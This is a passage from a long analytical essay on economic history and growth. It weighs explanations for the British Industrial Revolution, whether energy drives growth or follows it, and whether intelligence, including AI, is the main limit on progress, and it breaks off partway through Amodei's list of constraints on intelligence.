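Steam's early contribution looks even smaller in growth accounting. Crafts estimates that steam added 0.01 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in 1760–1800 and 0.02 in 1800–1830, about a twentieth of the growth in output per worker. With railways included, it added 0.20 points in 1830–1850 and 0.38 in 1850–1870, roughly a quarter of the growth. Water remained the main source of industrial power for decades after James Watt patented his steam engine in 1769.

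| Year | Steam (horsepower) | Water (horsepower) | Steam's share, including wind in the total | Yearly cost of one steam horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | 6% | £33.50 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | 21% | £20.40 |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 | 47% | £20.40 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | 90% | £8.00 |

These estimates leave out any help that steam gave to other inventions. Crafts thinks this was negligible before 1850, because inventors had designed the main textile machines for other kinds of power. But engines burned only a tenth of England's coal in 1800, according to an estimate cited in Soft Machines' *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels*. Most of the rest heated homes, furnaces and salt pans, so steam's small contribution doesn't show that coal contributed little.

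### Cities near coalfields

In *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution*, Fernihough and O'Rourke (2014) used the populations of about 2,150 European cities between 1300 and 1900 to test whether being near coal began to matter once the new technologies arrived. They measured each city's distance from the nearest of 124 major coalfields. Their method accounts for permanent differences between cities, trends across Europe and changes within each country. Companies might have opened mines near cities that were already growing, so Fernihough and O'Rourke also predicted each city's access to coal from its distance to rocks of the Carboniferous period, which often contain coal.

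Before 1750, being near coal made no difference to a city's growth. After 1750, cities near coal grew faster, and the effect appeared later outside the United Kingdom. This is strong evidence that coal influenced where industry grew. Fernihough and O'Rourke also attribute about 60% of European city growth between 1750 and 1900 to coal-using technology.

The 60% figure is much less reliable. Cities near coal may have grown partly by drawing people from other cities, and the method can't separate this from new growth. The figure also depends on Fernihough and O'Rourke's arbitrary choice of how to scale distance, which in effect compared every city with an imaginary one 10,000 kilometres from coal. If the imaginary city were 1,000 kilometres away, the estimated effect on the logarithm of population would halve for a city 100 kilometres from a coalfield. The abstract of their published article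 (2021) reports the faster growth near coalfields but not the 60%.

### High wages and cheap coal

The economic historian Robert Allen thinks coal mattered because of its price relative to labour. In *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2010), he argues that foreign trade made London grow from about 50,000 people in 1500 to a million in 1800. This growth raised wages and the price of firewood, and by 1580 charcoal cost twice as much as coal for the same energy. People then redesigned their houses and workshops to burn coal.

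By the eighteenth century, a London labourer in full-time work earned about four times what a family needed for a bare subsistence diet. Labourers in Beijing, Delhi and Florence earned only about enough for that diet. These wages contradict Pomeranz's view that living standards in the richest parts of Europe and China were similar.

High wages and cheap fuel made some machines profitable only in Britain. Suppose a machine replaces two workers, burns 40 tons of coal a year and costs £10 a year in interest and repairs. On an English coalfield where a worker earns £20 a year and coal costs 5 shillings a ton, the machine costs £20 a year in total and saves £40 in wages. In a French town where a worker earns £12 and coal costs 25 shillings, it costs £60 and saves £24, so an inventor would have no reason to spend years perfecting it for French customers.

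*Why was the Industrial Revolution British*, Allen's summary of his theory on VoxEU, gives two examples. By the late 1780s England had more than 20,000 spinning jennies, hand-powered machines that spun several threads at once. France had 900, although its government promoted them. France also built an ironworks in Burgundy with English furnaces and experienced English engineers, but it failed because coal was too expensive. The ironworks is better evidence for Allen's theory, because France had the knowledge and the money.

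Judy Stephenson has challenged Allen's wage figures, many of which come from the building accounts of large London institutions. Stephenson (2016), in *Real contracts and mistaken wages*, found that building contractors had become common by the late seventeenth century and that workers received less than the recorded daily rates, by her estimate 20% to 30% less. In *On archives, macroeconomics and labour markets*, published by the Economic History Society, she writes that lowering the figures by 25% would put London's real wages towards the bottom of those in the advanced economies of north-western Europe. Allen (2017), in *Real Wages Once More*, replied that no correction of this kind would change the comparison with the rest of the world.

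Stephenson (2019), in *Mistaken wages*, concludes that English wages were no higher than elsewhere in Europe. But if the estimate of London wages were cut by 25%, a labourer there would have earned three times subsistence instead of four, still far more than a labourer in Florence or Delhi. High wages may therefore help explain why the Industrial Revolution didn't begin in Italy or India, but they can't explain why it began in Britain rather than the Netherlands, where workers were also well paid and coal cost about as much as in London.

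### Parliament after 1688

In 1688 Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary and took firmer control of taxation. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that this Glorious Revolution solved a commitment problem. Earlier kings had forced people to lend them money and sometimes failed to repay it. After 1688 the king could not easily break a promise that Parliament had approved, so lenders trusted the government and property owners felt safer.

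Government interest rates fit this argument well. The state paid up to 14% on long-term loans in the early 1690s and about 3% by the 1730s. But Clark found no similar drop in the returns on land and private loans, which would have fallen if people had begun to feel their property was much safer. Lenders had good reason to trust the government more, but most investors may already have felt that their property was secure.

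The timing of patents doesn't fit the 1688 revolution either. England had had a patent law since 1624, but the number of patents rose rapidly only from the 1760s, some seventy years after the revolution. Patents are an imperfect measure of invention, though, because they were expensive and many inventors did without them.

Allen adds that France had lower taxes than England, and that French property rights were, if anything, too strong. In eighteenth-century Provence, landowners could block useful irrigation projects because no law forced them to sell. The British Parliament passed acts that overrode owners to enclose land and build roads and canals. If these acts helped growth, the revolution of 1688 may have mattered more for making government effective than for protecting property.

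### Skills and useful knowledge

Other places had coal but used it later. Coke furnaces and steam engines did not reach all the coalfields of northern France, Belgium and western Germany until the middle of the nineteenth century. Defenders of the ideas account attribute the delay to a shortage of people who could build and repair the machines.

*The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2023) compared how English counties grew between the 1760s and the 1830s. Industry grew most where wages had been low and mechanical skills high. Literacy, banks and nearness to coal explained little. The wage result is awkward for Allen's argument that high wages encouraged mechanization, since employers in low-wage counties had less to gain from replacing workers with machines. He could answer that even these counties paid more than most of Europe, and that mill owners chose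 the lower-wage parts of a high-wage country.

The finding about coal seems to conflict with Fernihough and O'Rourke's, but the different periods studied may explain this. The county study ends in the 1830s, when water still supplied about as much power as steam. The city data continue to 1900, long after steam had overtaken water.

Skills were partly a result of industrialisation as well as a cause. VoxEU's *Human capital formation during the first Industrial Revolution* reports that English counties with more steam engines also had more engineers and machine makers, but not better primary schooling. Early industry needed people who could file a valve or cut a gear, and they usually learned these skills in a workshop.

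### One machine, from Newcomen to Watt

Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Devon, built an engine in 1712 to pump water out of mines. It filled a cylinder with steam, then sprayed in cold water to condense the steam and leave a partial vacuum. Atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down, raising a pump rod at the other end of a beam. Each new charge of steam had to reheat the cylinder, which wasted much of the heat. According to Crafts, the engine burned about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour.

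The first steam engines wasted fuel, but they were worth running at coal mines, which had heaps of coal too small to sell. The mines also badly needed pumps, because flooding had kept them from going deeper than about 50 metres, according to the Economics Observatory. To build the engines, people had to know that the atmosphere has weight.

James Watt, a Scottish instrument maker, began working on the engine in 1763. He realised that the steam could condense in a separate vessel, so the cylinder could stay hot. This cut coal use to about 12.5 pounds. He patented the idea in 1769, but his engines came into commercial use only in 1776. One reason was that nobody could make a large cylinder round enough for the piston to fit tightly. The ironmaster John Wilkinson solved this with a machine he had developed for boring cannon.

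Watt also had trouble financing his steam engine. His first backer went bankrupt, and Matthew Boulton, a Birmingham manufacturer, took over the backer's share of the patent. In 1775 the patent had only eight years left, too few to recover the cost of development, so the partners persuaded Parliament to extend it to 1800. They charged customers a third of the money the engine saved on fuel compared with a Newcomen engine.

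A 20-horsepower engine of Watt's design, running 4,000 hours a year, would burn about 625 tons less coal than a Newcomen engine. That saving would be worth £156 a year at a pit where coal cost 5 shillings a ton, and £625 at a tin mine that brought in coal by sea at 20 shillings. Cheap coal therefore explains Newcomen's engine much better than Watt's, which was most valuable where coal was expensive. The tin and copper mines of Cornwall were among Watt's best customers.

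Boulton and Watt also used the patent to sue rivals, and critics say this delayed better engines. But in Crafts's figures for textile mills, steam power cost the same in 1830 as in 1800, so the end of the patent did not quickly make power cheaper there. High-pressure engines, which used much less coal, became practical for mills only after engineers built better boilers in the 1840s.

Many early steam engines also helped waterwheels instead of replacing them. *Limited waterpower contributed to rise of steam power in British "Cottonopolis"* (2024) counts at least 213 that pumped water back to a wheel or millpond by 1800. Mill owners bought them to keep the wheels turning when rivers were low.

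### Necessity, timing and place

The evidence for Wrigley's claim that coal was necessary is stronger for growth after 1830 than for the start of the Industrial Revolution. Output grew faster from the 1780s, when steam contributed almost nothing and water could still power most of the new mills. Coal was already important for heat, but Britain could perhaps have begun to industrialise by burning more wood. It is much harder to see how it could have made 2.5 million tonnes of iron in 1850 that way. The main reason to doubt that coal was necessary even then is Clark and Jacks's argument that Britain could have imported wood from the Baltic, but they didn't show that the forests could have supplied enough for heavy industry.

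The ideas account explains the timing best. Coke smelting, better engines and spinning machines were new, whereas the coal had always been there and Parliament had controlled taxation for decades before growth sped up. Allen's theory can also explain part of the timing, since wages and fuel prices gave inventors a growing reason to work on such machines. The institutions account explains the timing less well, though Watt's patent shows that Parliament could make a long and expensive project worth financing.

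Coal and prices help explain where industry grew. They account for the failure of the ironworks in Burgundy and the growth of cities near coalfields, but not for the slow start in Belgium, which had its own coal. Naudé (2026) argues in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* that several conditions had to coincide. That is probably true, but some conditions were easier to copy than others. Once British engineers had made engines efficient enough to run on expensive coal, other countries could use them without Britain's wages, coalfields or Parliament.

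## Does energy cause growth or follow it?

Britain's coal use had been rising for two centuries when its economic growth sped up, and afterwards coal and output rose together. Cheap coal helped people make iron, but people who earned more from iron also bought more coal, so it is hard to tell how much each caused the other. The same problem arises today, because energy use and income still rise together in most countries. Economists have used the better data from recent decades to work out which causes which.

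### The cost-share puzzle

Anyone who thinks energy drives growth has to explain why people spend so little on it. *Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2019) reports that spending on fossil fuels equalled about 3% of American output in 1949, and that this share has swung widely since, without a clear trend.

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved that small shares imply small effects. In an efficient economy,

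% change in output = producer's sales as a share of GDP × % change in its productivity

If oil companies learn to produce the same oil with 1% fewer inputs, they free workers and machines worth 1% of their sales for other firms to use. Baqaee (2025) explains in *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* that, under perfect competition, the economy's gain depends only on this saving, not on how easily buyers can replace the oil or how long the supply chains are.

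If spending on energy is 5% of GDP and a country loses 10% of its energy, Hulten's theorem implies that output falls by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5%, about three months of ordinary growth in a rich country. The same arithmetic implies that losing all its energy would reduce output by only 5%, which is absurd, because every factory and hospital would stop.

The theorem is exact only for tiny changes. For larger ones the result depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between energy and everything else. If energy and output both start at 1, and E is the fraction of energy that remains, the CES formula gives

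Y = [0.05 × E^ρ + 0.95]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

| Assumption | Output lost with 10% less energy | Output lost with 50% less energy |
|---|---|---|
| Hulten's theorem | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| σ = 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 0.5% | 3.4% |
| σ = 0.5 | 0.6% | 4.8% |
| σ = 0.1 | 0.8% | 31% |
| σ = 0.02 | 4.5% | 47% |
| σ = 0 | 10% | 50% |

The Cobb-Douglas production function assumes an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1 between energy and other inputs. Under that assumption, a country that lost 99% of its energy would keep 79% of its output, so the function is unsuitable for severe shortages. For a 10% cut, however, moderate complementarity hardly changes the estimated output loss. Energy's small cost share badly understates that loss only if σ is very close to zero.

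P2P Foundation's *Contribution of Energy to Economic Growth* reproduces the abstract of a 2013 article by Robert Ayres, Jeroen van den Bergh and others, who argue that physical limits on substitution make energy much more important than its cost share suggests. A motor already running at full speed can't use more electricity, so its owner won't buy more, however valuable electricity is to the business. This is a reasonable answer to economists who ask why firms don't buy more energy. But it supports a low σ better than it supports the very large output elasticities that Ayres and Warr estimated, because extra electricity alone adds nothing if the motor can't use it.

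### The oil shocks of the 1970s

*The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) extends Hulten's theorem to large changes. Baqaee and Farhi point out that Walmart and the electricity industry each have sales of roughly 4% of American GDP, so the original theorem implies that losing part of either would do equal damage. Their results support what most people would expect, that a loss of electricity would be much worse.

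When oil becomes scarce and buyers can't do without it, they spend a larger share of their income on it, so each further barrel lost does more damage than the last. Using the average of that share before and after the shock gives a good approximation of the total damage.

Oil cost about $3.50 a barrel in 1972, $11 in 1974 after the members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, cut supplies, and $37 at its peak in 1980. Spending on crude oil rose from 1.8% of world GDP in 1972 to 7.6% in 1979. Baqaee and Farhi estimated that by 1980 oil production was 13% below its earlier trend. The theorem alone gives a loss of 1.8% × 13% = 0.23% of world output. With the average share, the loss is

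½ × (1.8% + 7.6%) × 13% = 0.61%

or almost three times as much. The size of the shock is uncertain, but the threefold increase doesn't depend on it. The figures also imply an elasticity. For a 13% shortfall to raise oil's share that much, σ has to be about 0.08.

Spread over seven years, a loss of 0.61% is still less than 0.1 percentage points a year, while growth in gross world product fell by 1.2 points between the 1960s and the 1970s. Baqaee and Farhi expect the true loss to be larger, because their calculation leaves out people working less and firms investing less. Even if the loss were several times larger, other causes would account for most of the slowdown.

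In their simulations of the American economy, a large loss of productivity in oil and gas does much more harm than an equal loss in retail trade, which has similar sales. Almost every industry uses oil, and moving workers into oil production does little to replace what is lost. An equally large improvement in oil production helps much less than the loss hurts. This fits earlier evidence that oil price rises affect the American economy more than price falls do.

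The same effect works slowly in other parts of the economy, where it produces Baumol's cost disease. If every American industry had kept its 1948 share of sales, total factor productivity would have risen by about 87% by 2014. It rose by 68%, because spending shifted towards industries where productivity grew slowly.

### Little substitution at first, more later

After an oil shock, a family with an oil boiler still has to heat its house that winter. Over ten years it can insulate the walls and buy a better boiler, and engineers can design boilers that nobody would have paid for when oil was cheap. Hassler and colleagues built this difference into a model of the American economy. Capital and labour combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, and the result combines with fossil energy in a CES function:

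Y = [(1 − γ) · (A · K^α · L^(1−α))^ρ + γ · (A_E · E)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

A_E is energy-saving technology, which rises when people learn to do the same work with less fuel, and γ sets the weight of energy. In American data since 1949, energy's share of income closely follows the price of energy, which means users barely cut back within a year when it gets more expensive. Hassler and colleagues therefore put σ close to zero and use 0.02 for their main illustration. If σ were much above 0.05, A_E would have to swing implausibly from year to year.

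Hassler and colleagues then inferred the level of energy-saving technology, A_E, in each year. It grew by 0.1% a year from 1949 to 1973 and by 2.54% a year from 1973 to 2009. Growth in the technology that saves capital and labour slowed around 1973. They conclude that inventors had shifted their effort to saving whatever had become expensive, which economists call directed technical change.

This lets the economy escape its dependence on a scarce fuel without finding a substitute for it. In the model, if energy-saving technology did not respond to prices and grew too slowly, energy's share of income would climb towards 100%. When it does respond, the share settles at about 7%, and consumption keeps growing by about 1.9% a year. Because energy's share is so small, slowing other technology by 0.1 percentage points a year is enough to make energy-saving technology grow about 1.3 points a year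 faster.

The jump after 1973 is weaker evidence than it looks. When σ is almost zero, A_E is nearly the same as output per unit of fossil fuel, so the estimate mostly restates that Americans began to get more output from each unit. Part of the change could come from the growth of services, or from fossil fuels being replaced by nuclear power, which the model doesn't count. Hassler and colleagues checked manufacturing separately and found a similar but smaller jump, so services can't be the whole explanation.

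*Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2021), the published version of the study, keeps both main conclusions. Other modellers assume elasticities of substitution of 0.4 to 0.5 over five to ten years, which is consistent with substitution getting easier over time. *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (2021), a global model by Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, also combines low substitution in the short run with fairly stable cost shares over longer periods.

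The harm from a lasting shortage can also grow over time, because firms own fewer machines when machines cost more. In a model of an American trade war by Baqaee and Hannes Malmberg, long-run consumption falls by 0.6% if the stock of machines and buildings stays fixed, and by 2.6% if it can shrink. Tariffs aren't the same as an energy shortage, but a shortage that made steel and cement more expensive to produce could have a similar effect.

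### Tests of which comes first

Many researchers have tried to answer the question with statistics alone, usually by testing for Granger causality, named after the economist Clive Granger. Energy use Granger-causes output if past energy use and past output together predict this year's output better than past output alone. The test can mislead because one thing can predict another without causing it, as when families buy heating oil before a cold winter.

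Granger-causality studies of energy use and output have reached every possible conclusion. Goff describes a study of 26 mostly rich countries from 1971 to 2014, in which energy use Granger-caused output below an income of $48,170 per person and output Granger-caused energy use above it. Another study, of 16 European Union countries from 1997 to 2014, found that output Granger-caused non-renewable energy use but not the reverse.

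Bruns, Gross and Stern (2014), in *Is There Really Granger Causality between Energy Use and Output?*, examined this literature as a whole. They tested whether effects showed up more clearly in studies with more data, as genuine effects should. They also allowed for overfitting, which happens when a model uses so many past years as predictors that it fits random noise. This happens easily because a country may have only forty or fifty years of data. They found few robust results. The exception was that income causes energy use in studies that account for energy prices. Bruns and Stern (2015) refined the method and found no genuine relation in their sample. Overfitting explained why the sample had more statistically significant results than chance should produce.

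These results are a good reason to ignore any single causality test, including the one with the $48,170 threshold, but they don't show that energy has no effect on output. Stern suggests in *Does Energy Consumption Drive Economic Growth?* that the effect is too small for the tests to detect. If 1% more energy raises output by 0.05%, an unexpected 2% rise in energy use adds only 0.1% to output, which ordinary booms and recessions would hide. An unexpected 2% rise in output might raise energy use by more than 1%, which is much easier to detect. Stern also notes that a fuel shortage cuts both energy use and output, while a better engine can cut energy use and raise output, so the two effects can cancel out in the data.

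### Scarce energy and abundant energy

David Stern, an economist at the Australian National University, thinks both sides are right about different periods. In *The Role of Energy in Economic Growth* (2010), he argues that energy strongly limits growth when it is scarce and has much less effect when it is abundant. The CES formula explains the difference, because with σ at 0.5, doubling energy supply raises output by 33% if energy initially receives half of all income, but by only 2.6% if it receives 5%.

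Stern and Kander (2010) tested this idea on 200 years of Swedish data and found an elasticity below 1 between energy and the combination of capital and labour. Stern writes on the website Resilience that growing energy use and better energy technology were the main sources of Swedish growth in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. By the late twentieth century, technology that made workers more productive had become more important. Energy's share of costs fell a lot over the same period, as expected when a plentiful input has an elasticity below 1.

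This formula is the most convincing way to reconcile the two sides, because it explains the falling cost share, the severe effects of shortages and the modest benefits of extra energy. But the evidence for it comes largely from one country. In *Energy and Economic Growth: The Stylized Facts*, Csereklyei, Rubio-Varas and Stern (2016) had long-run cost-share data only for Sweden and the United Kingdom.

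*Why we should use more energy, not less*, by Skogsberg, summarises an argument by the engineer and writer J. Storrs Hall that energy still matters in rich countries. Hall calculates that usable energy grew by about 7% a year for roughly three centuries, with 2 percentage points coming from more energy per person, 2 from greater efficiency and 3 from population growth. American energy use per person stopped growing in the 1970s, and Hall blames this for the lack of progress since then in everything except computing, which needed little energy.

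Prices are evidence against Hall's argument, though the timing fits it. If a shortage of energy had held Americans back, energy should have stayed expensive. The real price of oil was back to its pre-crisis level by 1986, yet energy use per person didn't return to its old path. American output per person also kept growing at close to 2% a year. Hall may still be right about particular technologies, such as nuclear power, where he thinks regulation stopped people from building what they wanted.

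### Energy use and income across countries

Csereklyei and colleagues compared 99 countries from 1971 to 2010. In each decade, a country with 1% higher income per person used about 0.7% more energy per person. A country twice as rich as another therefore used about 62% more energy per person, and its energy intensity (energy use per unit of output) was about 19% lower.

The 0.7 figure barely changed in forty years. Energy intensity fell mainly in countries that were getting richer, and it tended to rise slightly in countries that weren't growing, so there was no improvement that all countries shared regardless of growth. The technology that saved energy seems to have arrived together with the technology that raised incomes. Growth could have paid for better equipment, or better equipment could have produced growth, so the pattern alone doesn't show which comes first.

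Energy use per unit of output also became more similar across countries. It usually fell fastest in countries where it had been high in 1971, and it rose in many where it had been low, including several oil producers.

Industrialisation can raise energy intensity, the energy used per unit of output. Contucci, Osabutey and Zimmaro (2025), in *A New Lens on the Sustainability of the AI Revolution*, report that output per unit of energy in England and Wales fell from about 21 cents per kilowatt-hour before industrialisation to 11 cents early in the Industrial Revolution, then recovered only to about 13. They attribute the fall to inefficient machines that engineers did not yet understand scientifically, and warn that AI could repeat the pattern. Cheap coal explains the fall at least as well, because people tend to waste fuel when they have little reason to save it.

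They also find that the poorest countries today produce the most output per unit of energy, the opposite of what Csereklyei and colleagues found. The difference probably comes from firewood and other traditional fuels. Csereklyei and colleagues count these fuels and warn that omitting them makes the poorest countries look far more efficient than they are.

### Decoupling

Relative decoupling means that energy use grows more slowly than output, while absolute decoupling means that energy use falls as output grows. For the world as a whole, only relative decoupling has occurred. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics, estimates in *State of Energy Policy 2026* (2026) that the world uses about 30% less energy per unit of output than in 2000. This fall of about 1.4% a year has been too slow to offset growth in output.

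| Period | Fall in world energy intensity per year |
|---|---|
| 1971–2010 (99 countries) | 1.1% |
| 2000–2025 | about 1.4% |
| Since 2019 | 1.3% |
| 2024 | about 1% |
| 2025 (preliminary) | 1.8% |

The first row comes from Csereklyei and colleagues and the rest from the IEA, including *Energy Efficiency 2025* (2025) and a commentary on the slow pace since 2019. In 2025 energy intensity fell by over 3% in China and over 4% in India. World energy demand still rose by 1.3%, and electricity demand by around 3%, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*.

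In a few rich countries, energy use per person has fallen while incomes rose. Between 1971 and 2010, it fell by about 13% in the United Kingdom (0.35% a year) and 6% in Denmark (0.16% a year). Csereklyei and colleagues found too few such countries to change the general pattern. Energy use isn't certain to keep falling in rich countries. American energy demand rose by more than 2% in 2025, faster than China's 1.7%, as the IEA reports in *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*.

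National figures can also leave out energy used abroad. If Britain closes a steelworks and imports the steel, its energy use falls even though its people use as much steel as before. To correct for this, researchers add the energy used abroad to make a country's imports and subtract the energy used at home to make its exports. If a country uses 100 units at home, 15 of them for exports, and its imports took 35 units to make, its corrected total is 120. The correction usually makes decoupling look weaker in rich countries that import many manufactured goods.

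Trade can't explain the fall in global energy intensity, since the world as a whole has no imports. Csereklyei and colleagues cite studies showing that better technology within industries explains more of the fall than shifts between broad types of industry. At least part of the decoupling is therefore real.

### The rebound effect

Improving energy efficiency doesn't always reduce energy use by as much as expected, because it makes energy services cheaper. Someone who buys a car that needs half the fuel may drive further, and may spend the rest of the saving on a flight. Economists call this the rebound effect.

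The elasticity of substitution determines part of its size. In the formula that Hassler and colleagues use, if output and the price of energy stay the same,

% change in energy use = (σ − 1) × % improvement in energy-saving technology

With σ at 0.02, a 1% improvement in energy efficiency cuts energy use by 0.98%, so there is almost no rebound. At 0.5 it cuts energy use by 0.5%, and above 1 it raises energy use. Rebound should therefore grow over time as people find new uses for cheaper energy. Better technology also raises output and lowers the price of energy, which both increase rebound.

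Steam engines are the classic case of greater efficiency leading to greater energy use. Watt's design used far less coal than Newcomen's for the same work, yet the total coal burned in engines rose enormously because efficient engines were worth using in many more places. Garrett's model implies that efficiency gains always increase total energy use. The fall in British and Danish energy use per person suggests that this need not happen within one country, though the figures don't correct for imports.

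### How to separate cause from consequence

Energy prices can help show whether new supplies or rising incomes drive up energy use, which quantities alone can't do. New supplies should make energy cheaper as people use more of it, while rising incomes should make it more expensive. Over the past 150 years energy has become much cheaper relative to wages, which suggests that better ways of supplying energy caused part of the increase in use. But wages also rose because workers became more productive for other reasons, so the comparison can't show how large that part was.

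Supply shocks that begin outside the economy under study are more informative. In 2026 an energy price shock hit Bangladesh and Pakistan, which depend on imported liquefied natural gas. The IEA reports in *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* that conservation measures there cut electricity use. Economists could compare factories in these countries with similar factories elsewhere that had secure supplies. If output fell by no more than energy's share of costs implies, Hulten's theorem would be accurate enough even for a severe shortage. If output fell by nearly as much as electricity use, energy was the scarce input in those factories.

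Evidence from shortages can't show how much extra energy would add to growth. To measure that, researchers would need to study places that suddenly gained cheap energy for reasons unrelated to their growth, such as towns along a new power line built to connect two distant cities. The energy account implies that these towns should grow much faster than similar towns without the line, whether rich or poor. If Stern is right, the gains should be large only where energy was scarce before.

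## Is intelligence the main limit on progress?

If Stern is right, extra energy adds much to growth only where energy is scarce. Extra intelligence may work the same way, adding much only if thinking is what the economy lacks. Most forecasts of explosive growth assume that thinking is what it lacks. Magnus Vinding, who doubts that growth will speed up again, thinks much of the disagreement comes from how people connect two meanings of the word "intelligence".

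### Two models of what limits growth

Intelligence can mean an individual's cognitive abilities, such as reasoning and memory, or the ability to reach a wide range of goals. A brilliant engineer alone on an island can't build a bridge, but a construction firm can, because it has steel, cranes, survey maps and people who know how to work together.

Vinding describes two deliberately simple models. In the cognitive-ability model, human thinking is by far the main limit on technology. Once machines think better than people, they improve themselves, and the economy may double every few months or weeks. In the many-bottlenecks model, thinking is one limit among many, alongside instruments, factories and materials. Each generation of tools already helps make the next, so machines that think better than people would keep growth near its present trend. Vinding finds the many-bottlenecks model much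 more plausible.

In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding borrows an example from the technologist Ramez Naam. Intel's engineers used computers to design faster chips, which made their computers better at designing chips, yet Intel's growth slowed as the company got bigger. The example fits the intelligence account less well than Naam suggests, because Intel's improvements depended on hundreds of human engineers, whom the company couldn't copy.

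Vinding also points out that computers have been far better than people at arithmetic since about 1950, while world growth has slowed since the 1960s. This is weak evidence, since people still had to decide what to calculate. A machine that could do a researcher's whole job would remove that constraint. Human history is a better test, because brains and technology have changed at very different speeds.

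### The collective brain

Human brains have changed little in 20,000 years, and Vinding notes that some earlier groups may have had brains 15–20% larger than today's average. Over the same period people went from stone tools to computers. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes this to a "collective brain". People copy skills from one another, occasionally improve them and pass them on, so a society can know far more than any member could work out alone.

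Henrich's examples include the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who died in the Australian interior in 1861. They had been eating nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people knew how to prepare safely. The explorers probably skipped some of the steps. The Yandruwandha had learned the method over generations, and the explorers couldn't work it out in a few weeks.

In *Innovation in the Collective Brain* (2016), Michael Muthukrishna and Henrich argue that innovation depends on how many people are in contact, how accurately they learn from one another and how much they vary in what they try. Kremer's model includes only the number of people. Contact matters because most inventions combine existing ones. The printing press, for instance, combined a screw press, metal type and oil-based ink.

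In 2013, Maxime Derex and colleagues tested the effect of group size by having 366 men play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The players saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a complicated fishing net, then made tools over 15 rounds and could copy other members of their group. Larger groups were less likely to lose these skills, more likely to improve on them and more likely to keep making both tools.

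More contact isn't always better, though. In 2016 Derex and the anthropologist Robert Boyd compared groups of six in which all members could see each other's work with groups that had only partial contact. The partly connected groups found more complex solutions, because people in fully connected groups tended to copy the same early success. This is a reason to doubt that a million copies of one AI system would produce a million times as many ideas.

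Evidence from real societies is harder to interpret. In 2010 Michelle Kline and Boyd counted the kinds of fishing tool that ten Pacific island societies had around the time of early contact with Europeans. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. In their data, a society with twice as many people had about a fifth more kinds of tool. But the fit is loose, since Yap had 43 kinds with about 4,800 people, while the Trobriand Islands had 19 with 8,000.

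Mark Collard and colleagues found no such link among hunter-gatherers, whose toolkits depended more on the risk of running out of food, though they did find one among farmers and herders. In 2016 Collard joined Krist Vaesen and others in arguing that the models make doubtful assumptions about whom people copy, and that changes in technology in the archaeological record often don't match changes in population. These criticisms weaken the claim that population size alone determines technology, but they don't support the cognitive-ability model, because none of the critics attributes the differences to individual intelligence.

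Henrich's theory of the collective brain could also support a forecast of fast growth. AI systems can copy what they have learned without mistakes, share it instantly and run in large numbers, all of which would enlarge the collective brain. The theory is therefore evidence against one extremely clever machine transforming the economy by itself, but it is consistent with a very large number of connected machines doing so.

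### Test scores and missing inventors

Differences in average ability might still matter between countries. In 2006 the economist Garett Jones and the psychologist W. Joel Schneider added national IQ scores to 1,330 growth regressions, each with a different set of control variables. The scores were statistically significant in 99.8% of them. Each extra IQ point was associated with about 0.11 percentage points more growth a year, so a country with a ten-point advantage would be about 70% richer after fifty years than an otherwise similar country.

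The IQ scores are unreliable. They came from a 2002 collection by Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen, who had test results for only 81 countries, many from small or unrepresentative groups. Richer countries also feed and teach their children better, which raises scores, so some of the causation runs from income to IQ. The psychologist James Flynn found that American scores rose by about 14 points between 1932 and 1978. On Jones and Schneider's estimate, that should have added about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, yet growth stayed near 2%. Something else may have slowed growth by the same amount, though a simpler explanation is that high scores help poorer countries catch up but do much less for a country at the technological frontier.

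Jones and Schneider later studied immigrants to the United States. Each extra point in the average score of an immigrant's home country predicted about 1% higher wages, which would account for only about a sixth of the differences in (log) income between countries. If national scores matter more than that, the extra benefit must come from how people work together, as the theory of the collective brain would suggest.

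Research on inventors shows more directly that countries waste much of the ability they have. Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues linked patents to the tax records of 1.2 million American inventors. Children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes. Maths scores in third grade, at about age eight, explained less than a third of the gap in invention rates between children from richer and poorer families. Growing up near inventors made a large difference to whether children became inventors, and also affected the type of technology they later worked on. Bell and colleagues estimated that the United States would have four times as many inventors if everyone invented at the rate of white men from high-income families.

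Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule studied teenagers who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Those with higher scores later published more mathematics, so talent matters. But contestants from low-income countries published about a third fewer papers than contestants from rich countries with the same score. In both studies, opportunities to develop ability were scarcer than ability itself. AI might ease this shortage more than anything else has, because a company can train a system once and then copy it.

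### Marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that people should ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a little more intelligence adds when everything else stays the same. An air force needs both planes and pilots, he writes, and more pilots are little use when it has run out of planes. He lists five things that intelligence may have to wait for or can't change:

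- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells divide at their own pace, and many experiments have to happen one after another.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have many theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are so chaotic that even a vastly better computer could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- **Constraints from people.** Clinical trials, laws and habits all take time.
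- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

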